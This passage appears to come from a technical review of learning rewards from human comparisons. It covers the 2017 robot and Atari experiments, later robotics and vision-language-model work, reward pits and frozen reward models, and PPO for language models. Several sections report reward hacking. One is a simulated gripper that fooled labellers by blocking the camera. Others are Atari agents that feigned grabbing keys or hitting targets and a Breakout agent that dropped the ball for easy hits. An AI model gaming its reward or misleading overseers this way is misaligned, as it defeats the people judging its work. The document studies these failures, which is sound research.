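| Swimmer | Moving right as fast as possible |
| Half-Cheetah | Moving right as fast as possible |
| Ant (four legs) | Standing upright, or failing that, body higher up; if tied, moving right faster |
| Reacher (an arm) | Tip close to a target for the whole clip |
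| Pendulum | Pointing roughly upwards |
| Double pendulum | Both parts pointing up, cart near the middle of the track |

The instructions also told the labellers to judge only events they saw in the clip. This pushes people towards the reward model's assumption that a clip's value is the sum of the value of what happens in it. The labellers were thus applying somebody else's rule, including its tie-breakers. The eight tasks test whether a few hundred comparisons can teach a neural network a known goal, but they provide little evidence about people's own goals.

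### Results on the eight tasks

The researchers trained each robot on 700 human comparisons. As baselines, they also trained robots on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic oracle, which always chose the clip with more hidden reward, and trained others directly on the hidden reward.

With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on all eight tasks as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, though their training was less stable. Human answers were usually a little less useful than the oracle's. Depending on the task, 700 human comparisons were as useful as 350 to 700 from the oracle.

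With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the learned reward can credit useful behavior earlier. For example, the true reward gives a hopping robot nothing for crouching, but if a crouch often comes just before a good jump, preferred clips will tend to show both, and the reward model will learn to score crouching well too. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add two more mundane possible explanations, small changes in the scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions. They do not settle which explanation is right.

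On Ant, human feedback clearly outperformed the oracle's. The labellers were told to put standing upright first, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal. The hidden reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The human advantage came at least partly from the instruction, since the oracle's comparisons used a slightly different criterion.

Each human result also comes from a single training run, whereas the other curves, including the synthetic ones, average five. Because time was short, one of the researchers labelled Reacher and Half-Cheetah, so people outside the team labelled only six tasks. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule.

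### The backflip

To test the method on a goal that is hard to write down, the researchers taught the Hopper to do backflips. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Meanwhile it gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper.

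The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. In words, their code computes:

$$r = \text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backward speed})$$

"Effort" is larger when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already turning. The formula has no term for landing, although a robot that lands badly cannot easily keep spinning. Training with the formula produced backflips, but OpenAI called them a lot less elegant than the ones learned from comparisons.

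That is the researchers' own opinion of two videos, and another two hours of work might have improved the formula. Still, a person comparing clips can penalise an ugly landing without having anticipated it.

They also trained the Half-Cheetah, which normally runs on two legs, to move forward on one. This took 800 comparisons and again less than an hour. The researchers gave the feedback for both movements themselves, so the experiments show that comparisons can specify such movements, but not that someone who knew nothing about the system could have taught them.

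### Which parts mattered

The researchers next removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the robots on 700 answers from the synthetic oracle, with five runs for each version.

Robots did poorly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, because the behaviour it later had to score looked nothing like the behaviour it had learned from. A model trained only on robots thrashing about on the floor has little basis for scoring one that runs. Optimising this partial reward sometimes led to bizarre behaviour, most clearly in the Atari experiments.

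Choosing pairs by disagreement was not reliably better than choosing them at random, and on some tasks it was worse. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation. It picks the pairs the reward model is least sure about, but ideally it would pick those whose answers would most improve the robot's behaviour.

One version of the method used a single reward model instead of three. It could not choose queries by how much the networks' predictions differed, so it picked them at random. The fair test of the extra networks is therefore a comparison with the version that also picked queries at random but kept all three. Averaging the networks' predictions had helped in the researchers' early experiments.

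Performance differed greatly when the oracle compared single frames instead of clips, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Very short clips also save people little time, because a labeller first has to work out what is going on. Beyond a certain length, labelling time grows in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range, which for the robots meant 1.5 seconds.

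On the simulated robots, comparisons were much easier to learn from than scores. The scores were exact totals from the oracle, so human inconsistency cannot explain the result.

### What the feedback cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated costs only for their Atari runs. A day of computing cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labor, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon stop being worthwhile. At three to five seconds each, the 700 comparisons used to train a simulated robot would have cost $4 to $7 at the same wage.

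In the paper's abstract, Christiano and colleagues say that people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, but the version on the conference's website says about 0.1%. The higher figure fits the reported numbers better. Nine hundred comparisons of two 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of video, about 1% of the 70 hours of experience used to train the backflip. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for the Atari runs.

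### The gripper that seemed to hold something

OpenAI's post also describes a failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which made it look to the labellers as if the robot was holding it. The robot learned to do this because the labellers preferred those clips.

The reward model correctly predicted the labellers' choices, but those choices were wrong. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error, and the disagreement rule could not have flagged it, since three networks trained on the same mistaken labels will tend to agree. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The fix depended on someone noticing that the grasp was fake, and the post gives no figures for how often fake grasps occurred or how long they went unnoticed.

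### From simulation to real robots

Practice on a physical robot happens in real time and wears the robot out. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) addressed this by saving all their recordings and reusing them for new tasks. They collected more than 400 hours of data from a robot arm controlled by humans, earlier policies and simple scripts. For each new task, they learned a reward model, used it to score the whole archive, and trained a policy on the scored data without running the robot.

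People gave feedback by drawing. While moving through a video, an annotator drew a curve of how close the robot seemed to finishing the task, which produced hundreds of labelled frames a minute. Annotators agreed well on which moments in a video were better but not on the height of the curve. So Cabi and colleagues turned the drawings back into comparisons. Whenever the curve $s$ put frame $q$ more than 0.2 above frame $t$ of the same video, the reward model had to score it at least 0.1 higher or pay a penalty:

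$$\text{loss} = \max\{0,\ \hat r(x_t) - \hat r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

This loss drops to zero once the gap is large enough, unlike the logistic loss used in 2017. A second term trained the model to separate successful frames from unsuccessful ones.

Working from camera images, the trained arm could stack oddly shaped blocks, lift a cloth and plug in a USB stick, and in some cases it did better than people steering it by remote control. But the early reward models often gave high scores to undesired behaviour, errors the researchers called "delusions". To correct them, they ran the policy, had people draw progress curves for the episodes where it went wrong, and retrained, usually two or three times per task. As in the 2017 work, early labels were not enough, though here the new feedback came in rounds instead of a continuous stream. Drawing progress curves suits only some tasks. Cabi and colleagues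 expected it to be hard for walking, which repeats itself and has no end point.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) returned to comparisons and simulation, and criticised two of the choices made in 2017. One was TRPO, which discards experience after each update, so the agent needs a great deal of it and a person has to supervise for longer. PEBBLE instead stores all the experience for reuse and rescores it each time the reward model changes, so the scores stay current.

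The other criticism concerns the opening comparisons. A robot moving at random mostly twitches, and two clips of twitching give a labeller little to judge. PEBBLE therefore has a first phase with no human feedback, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the robot has already visited. By the time a person sees any clips, the robot has a varied set of movements. Lee and colleagues report that the method beat earlier preference-based ones on walking and object-handling tasks, and many later projects build on it.

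This kind of progress was hard to measure because tests with real people are slow and simulated labellers are too good. As a compromise, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced *B-Pref*, a benchmark whose simulated labellers are irrational in various ways. It measures both how well a method performs and how well it copes with this irrationality.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one successor to the disagreement rule, uses uncertainty to decide how the robot should move, before anyone chooses which clips to show. Its agent learns a model of the robot's physics, predicts possible futures, and picks the one with the highest total of predicted reward and uncertainty about the reward, the physics and the long-term value. It then requests comparisons of clips that look both promising and uncertain. This addresses the objection that the 2017 rule ignored whether a clip was worth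 learning about. On simulated tasks with a robot arm, where a program supplied all the preferences, the agent needed less experience on average than earlier methods.

### Letting a model compare the images

As of 2026, much of this research is about whether people need to give the comparisons at all. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can choose which of two pictures of a robot is closer to a goal described in words. RL-VLM-F, which Wang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward model on such choices.

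Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested the idea with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on three simulated tasks. They also had the model rank three, four or five images at once. Their formula for a ranking treats it as a series of choices, first the best image, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

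With two images, this is the usual formula for comparisons. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the reward | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model compares pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Model ranks several images (best list length) | 86% | 54% | 41% |
| Baseline with the true reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

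The differences between the model-labelled methods are mostly noise. Results varied widely from run to run, and the ranking row shows the best of three list lengths for each task. On two of the three tasks, the gap between these methods and the true reward is much larger than the differences between the methods. In 2017, by contrast, robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, whichever robot was used, but the tasks were different and people compared clips instead of still images.

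Katkuri and colleagues had to choose their tasks and camera angles carefully, because the models they tried struggled with complicated scenes and especially with grasping. They also made the robot transparent in the images so that it would not block the view. This avoids the problem of the 2017 gripper, but nobody can make a physical robot's arm transparent.

Other groups try to limit the damage from wrong labels. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) starts with easily produced automatic labels and uses a more reliable source only for selected pairs. The answers from that source also improve the automatic labeller. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points to a different loss, the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability. This loss cannot exceed 1 for any single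 label, so a confident mistake does limited harm. The 2017 assumption that labellers answer at random 10% of the time served the same purpose.

### Reusing preferences, and doing without a reward model

Human comparisons from one task may also be reusable for another. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human comparisons on each of a few simulated tasks and none on the new one. Their program represents each pair of clips by the difference between them, finds labelled pairs from the old tasks that play a similar role, and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. Agents trained this way matched or beat agents trained with perfect labels for the new task. When the old and new tasks used different robots, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. The method also outperformed training on labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that was far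 from current by then. The annotators were graduate students and staff who already knew robotics, so this experiment, too, did not test people new to the field.

A single score may not be enough for a real robot, because one person might want it to be fast and another might want it to be careful. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators describe in their own words the ways in which one attempt is better than another. One reward model learns to score behaviour on any of these descriptions, and the policy trains on the separate scores without merging them.

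*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses labelled demonstrations instead of comparisons. Each label describes a preference, such as where the robot should grip an object. The model learns to follow and recognise these labels, so it can label the demonstrations for a new task itself. On real robots, it followed the requested preference 92.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

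The reward model may also be unnecessary. *SP3O*, which includes the value of the state where a clip ends, updates the policy directly from comparisons. It collects many votes on the same pair of clips and uses the share of votes to estimate how much better one clip is. It then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, with a limit on each update. In tests on Ant, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer, it beat three other methods that use no reward model when episodes were long.

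The work also puts the 2017 choice of clip length on a firmer footing. Suppose a labeller has time to watch $N$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

$$\gamma^{L-1}\nu \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $\nu$ is the largest mistake the labeller makes about what happens after a clip ends. Longer clips leave less to guess about the future, which shrinks the first term. But the labeller then sees fewer of them, which increases the second. In simulations with Half-Cheetah, the best length grew as the labeller's time increased, as the formula predicts.

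This method needs roughly ten million answers to train one robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, because the simulated labeller answered 50 times for every pair in each of 100 rounds. A reward model avoids most of these questions because it can score new behaviour without asking anyone, which is how 700 answers were enough in 2017.

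## Atari games, with comparisons and demonstrations

Christiano and colleagues also tried their method on seven Atari games, where the policy and the reward model both had to learn from pixels. They used the same training loop as for the robots, but with 5,500 human comparisons per game instead of 700, and the results were more mixed.

### Seven games with the score covered up

In Beamrider and Space Invaders, the player shoots enemy ships. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks. Pong is table tennis, and Enduro is a car race. In Qbert, a creature hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots fish, picks up divers and has to surface for air.

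All these games show a score, so a reward model could have learned simply to read it. The researchers covered the score with a black background, along with the count of enemy ships in Beamrider and the speedometer in Enduro. They also did not tell the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended. In every game except Pong, the synthetic oracle treated the end of a game as a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

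The agents learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy together with an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come. A2C updates the policy after every five steps. For the first of the five, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \gamma^k\, \hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^5\, V(o_{t+5}) - V(o_t)$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\hat r$ the reward model's score. As with TRPO, actions with a high advantage become more likely. Sixteen copies of the agent played in parallel, for 50 million steps.

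The reward model scored the last four frames and did not receive the agent's action as input. Clips lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The first 500 comparisons showed an untrained agent. The reward model trained on them before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts out on arbitrary rewards may never recover from the habits it picks up. Later, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of new behaviour carried enough weight.

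Labellers had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips from it. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so being on a more advanced level, for example, did not count in an agent's favour.

### Where comparisons matched the score

With answers from the oracle, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beamrider and Pong, even with only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close but learned more slowly. They never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout, although they often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored about 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

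Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels from the oracle or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and their uneven hours concentrated the labels on a few stages of training. As with the robots, each human result comes from a single run.

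Qbert was the clear failure. Agents trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds can be confusing in that game.

On Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from. The oracle has the same problem because its preferences are based on the score. Human labellers tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. The advantage depended on the learning algorithm, though, since DQN, an older algorithm that learned from the real score, did about as well as the human-trained agent.

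### A new goal in Enduro and an endless rally in Pong

The researchers also trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, which the game does not reward. They made about 1,300 comparisons themselves, preferring clips in which the agent neither passed anyone nor fell behind. After four million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but it had trouble when the background changed. This is the only 2017 Atari result in which the goal differed from the game's, so it is the best evidence that the method can teach something other than the built-in score.

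The best-known failure was in Pong. As a test, the researchers collected all the comparisons, about 5,000 answers from the oracle, before reinforcement learning began. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips presumably contained many examples of losing points and few of winning them. DeepMind (2017) adds in its post on the research that the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations that nobody has judged, which leads the agent to seek them out.

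### Adding demonstrations

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses of the method. One was exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to find keys and avoid traps in a series of rooms, and an agent that moves at random hardly ever scores. Nearly all its clips are equally bad, so the labeller can't usefully compare them. The other weakness was that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. Ibarz and colleagues counted 750 comparisons an hour, each worth at most one bit.

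Their solution was to show the agent how to play first. The demonstrations came from an expert game tester, who recorded three to nine episodes of each game. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It plays the game, and a labeller compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. Optionally, a program pairs each of those clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons at no cost in human time.
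4. The reward model trains on all these labels.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed. The labeller compares randomly chosen pairs of clips from this play, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. This step repeats 500 times.

With real people, labelling took place about every six hours, or every twelve rounds.

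The agent used an extension of DQN called deep Q-learning from demonstrations. It learns a function $Q(o,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ on seeing $o$, and usually takes the action with the highest value. In its simplest form, training moves $Q(o_t,a_t)$ towards

$$\hat r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(o_{t+1}, a)$$

On steps from the demonstrations, a second loss applies as well:

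$$J_E = \max_a \big[\,Q(o,a) + m(a)\,\big] - Q(o, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The loss reaches zero only when the value of the expert's action is at least 1 higher than that of every alternative. The agent reuses its stored experience, rescoring each step with the latest reward model. It never discards the demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the 2017 games and dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added three that are hard to explore: Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and 6,300 at a falling rate during training. Reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. They compared four set-ups:

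- imitation of the demonstrations alone;
- comparisons alone, as in 2017 but with DQN;
- demonstrations and comparisons;
- demonstrations, comparisons and the automatic labels from step 3.

The oracle provided most of the labels, with three runs for each condition. Contractors labelled single runs of the third set-up, on the full schedule and on half of it.

### Where demonstrations helped and where they hurt

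The table gives approximate average scores on the full schedule with the oracle's labels. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm trained on the real score.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons alone | With demonstrations and automatic labels | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
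| Hero | 71,023 | not given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a significant difference, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. Recording the demonstrations at the game's normal speed took between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Qbert), while 6,800 comparisons took about nine hours. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

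The demonstrations hurt performance on Enduro because the expert played rather badly and the imitation loss kept pulling the agent back towards that play. When the researchers phased the loss out during training, Enduro improved, but Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got worse. The automatic labels helped on the three games that are hard to explore, but hurt on Breakout, where good players tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce behind it. The expert never did this, so the labels taught the reward model to prefer weaker play.

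The choice of learning algorithm also affected the results. With comparisons alone, DQN scored about 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 agents had scored nothing with the oracle's labels. But it scored only 3,000 on Beamrider, compared with 10,000 in 2017.

In the paper's abstract, the method is reported to beat imitation learning in seven games. In the results section, the count is eight, every game except Private Eye, with the method ahead in every condition in six games. According to the discussion, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation learning in seven of the nine games. The abstract's figure therefore seems to refer to the smallest amount of feedback, though the abstract doesn't mention this. The count of six may be lower because "every condition" also includes runs with human labels or with fewer demonstrations.

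The abstract also reports superhuman play on Pong and Enduro. "Superhuman" means better than the tester, who lost at Pong by eight points on average. Breakout might also have counted by that standard, since the agent scored 85 points to the tester's 38, although its results varied a lot between runs.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, worried that the oracle was just passing the game's reward to the agent in another form, and thought the fair comparison was with an agent trained on the real score. The last column of the table makes that comparison, and the learned reward does worse on seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues reply that the comparison is unequal because their agent had feedback on less than 1% of its steps. That is a fair answer about the amount of information, but it does not address the reviewer's other concern, that the results with real people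 were often worse.

In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface for air, even when every comparison was labeled correctly. The penalty for ending a game was small, and the agent could make up for it by shooting more fish in the time saved by not surfacing. Surfacing with a full load of divers earns far more than shooting fish, but comparisons convey the size of such differences poorly. OpenAI had reported in 2017, however, that agents trained on human feedback learned to value oxygen in Seaquest.

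### Reward pits

In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels worked better than the oracle's only on Beamrider. They did about as well on most games and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The researchers might have expected people to do better than the oracle on games that are hard to explore by rewarding steps in the right direction, as people had on Enduro in 2017.

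The labels show that people tried to help the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in particular directions, even though they had been told to judge only the outcome they could see. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. This probably happened because the reward model's input is only four frames, with no record of where the agent has been. The model therefore can't limit the reward for heading towards a door to the first time, so the agent can collect it repeatedly.

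Other attempts to help went wrong in simpler ways. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past because the restart gave it an easy hit. The same kind of help worked in Enduro, probably because moving towards the next car usually leads to passing it.

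Ordinary mistakes explain part of the gap. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the oracle's answers, performance barely fell in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Freezing the reward model

To test how good the learned rewards were, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game and froze it, so that it received no more labels. They then trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original training on any game, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

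*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes the agents' behavior. In Hero, the agent fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved as if to grab a key but didn't take it. In Private Eye, it seemed about to catch a suspect but never did.

All three agents collected the reward for an event without completing it. The labels show only which 25-step clip was better, so the reward model can give credit to the approach as well as the event. Christiano and colleagues thought this early credit might be why some simulated robots did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one. It is harmless as long as the approach usually leads to the event, but a new agent can learn to make the approach without completing the event, and then repeat it forever. Human error does not explain this behavior. Only one run used human labels, so the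 best of several runs must have used the oracle's labels.

In normal training, the labeller keeps comparing new clips, which can close the loophole. Once the agent regularly shoots past spiders, those shots appear in the clips. The labeller sees no spider die and prefers other clips, so the reward model lowers its score for near misses. Ibarz and colleagues liken this to adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples constructed to fool it. The correction takes time, and they also saw the true score fall for a while during normal training as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

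### Spotting the problem without a score

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari, since lasting reward hacking appeared only with frozen feedback. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the labels that repaired the loopholes nearly always came from the oracle, which reads the true score and never mistakes a near miss for a hit. A person watching a 1.7-second clip might well make that mistake, as people did with the gripper in 2017.

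The runs with human feedback suggest the opposite. In Breakout, an agent dropped the ball to earn an easy hit, getting a high reward while failing at the game, even though a person gave feedback throughout. Ibarz and colleagues attribute such cases to a mismatch between the game's reward and the one the person wanted to teach. But the 2017 instructions for Breakout told people not to let the ball fall, and the 2018 labellers probably did not want to teach an agent to drop it either.

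The researchers could also see the hacking easily because Atari games keep score. They plotted the predicted reward and the true score on the same graph and saw them diverge. The method is meant for tasks with no score, where they would have seen only the predicted reward rising. They could still have watched videos of the agent and noticed a failure such as an endless rally in Pong, if the failure was obvious and somebody looked at the right moment.

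*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reprints the graph, is more cautious. It argues that online feedback lets the user spot and correct attempts to hack the reward, but calls uncertainty about whether better reward models can overcome the problem in practice "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach.

### Can a learned reward train a second agent?

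The frozen models also raise the question of whether the method learns a reward function at all. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a reward that works only for the agent it was trained with is better seen as an aid to training that one policy. They repeated the freezing test on the simulated Half-Cheetah, with ten runs of reward learning and five new agents for each. The longer the original agent trained between rounds of labels, the better it became and the worse the new agents did. A skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the clumsy movements a new agent starts with.

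McKinney and colleagues also found that averaging several reward models can help. In a small grid world with two rooms, new agents trained on a single reward model sometimes did well and sometimes earned almost nothing. With an average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the average had fewer falsely high scores in places the data did not cover. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the 2017 practice of averaging three models, because choosing clips by how much the models disagreed did not help and slowed training. Dropping it may have made their frozen models easier to exploit, though McKinney and colleagues warn that results from small experiments may not hold in larger ones.

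Comparisons may not be the main cause of errors in learned reward models. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models trained directly on the true rewards along an expert's path in grid worlds and Atari games. Some learned a quite different function that happened to match the true rewards on that path. In one altered grid world, such a model would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

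One way to need fewer repairs is to start from a reward that is already roughly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a reward function that a person has written and learns a correction to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a labeller compares its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. The loss discourages changes where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's, on the theory that most loopholes come from rewards that are too high. In tests with simulated labels, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It still needs new comparisons in every round, as the 2018 protocol did.

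Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings cannot rely on such corrections. *OPRIDE* (2026) tries to limit the harm from uncorrected errors by weighting future rewards according to how uncertain its estimates are. Fifteen people with gaming experience supplied the comparisons for a test on five Atari games, and the method outperformed the competing methods on all five.

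## Training a language model against a learned reward

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI applied the same method to language models. The researchers used a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and added a penalty that kept the policy close to the model it started from.

### Writing as a series of actions

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated the prompt, such as a Reddit post to be summarised, as the starting state and each new token as an action. The reward model scored the text once, at the end.

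This is an unusual reinforcement learning problem. Nothing in the environment is random, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. GPT-2, the model used in 2019, has 50,257 possible actions at each step, but it is already pretrained on text and gives most of its probability to a few of them. The hard part is working out how much each of perhaps forty tokens contributed to the single score.

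### One round of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO as a simpler alternative to TRPO, the algorithm that trained the simulated robots. TRPO has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at each update. PPO uses ordinary gradient steps and changes the objective so that large moves stop paying off. For text, one round goes as follows:

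1. The policy writes a text for each of several hundred prompts.
2. The reward model scores the texts.
3. A second network, the value network, predicts after each token how much reward is still to come. A program uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage.
4. The program makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the others. It also trains the value network to predict better.

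The program then throws the batch away and the new policy writes another.

The advantage in step 3 starts from the value network's surprise at each token, the difference between what it predicted before the token and what it predicts afterwards, plus any reward received:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards, with less weight on later ones:

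$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 1 for text. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the program relies on the value network. Suppose a text of three tokens scores 1.0, and the value network predicted 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the first token and 0.4 after the second. The surprises are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which give these advantages:

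| $\lambda$ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the second token looks bad only because the value network lowered its prediction, which may have been a mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, each token's estimate is the final score minus the prediction just before that token. Errors in later predictions then don't affect the estimate, but it is noisier because it also depends on whatever the policy wrote next.

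Step 4 compares the token's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the policy wrote the text:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\Big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table follows a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it.

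| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Without clip | With clip | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Raising the probability of the good token from 0.12 to 0.15 doesn't increase the objective, so the gradient is zero and the token gets no further push upward. In the last row, a bad token has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens. Here the minimum is the unclipped value, so the gradient pushes the probability back down.

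On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The clip is meant to make it safe to reuse the batch for later updates. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it. The second average was negative because the unclipped version did far worse than random on Half-Cheetah.

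### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The clip limits how far the policy is likely to move in one round, but small moves can add up over thousands of rounds. The text experiments therefore had a second limit, measured from a frozen copy of the starting model, $\rho$. The aim is to maximise

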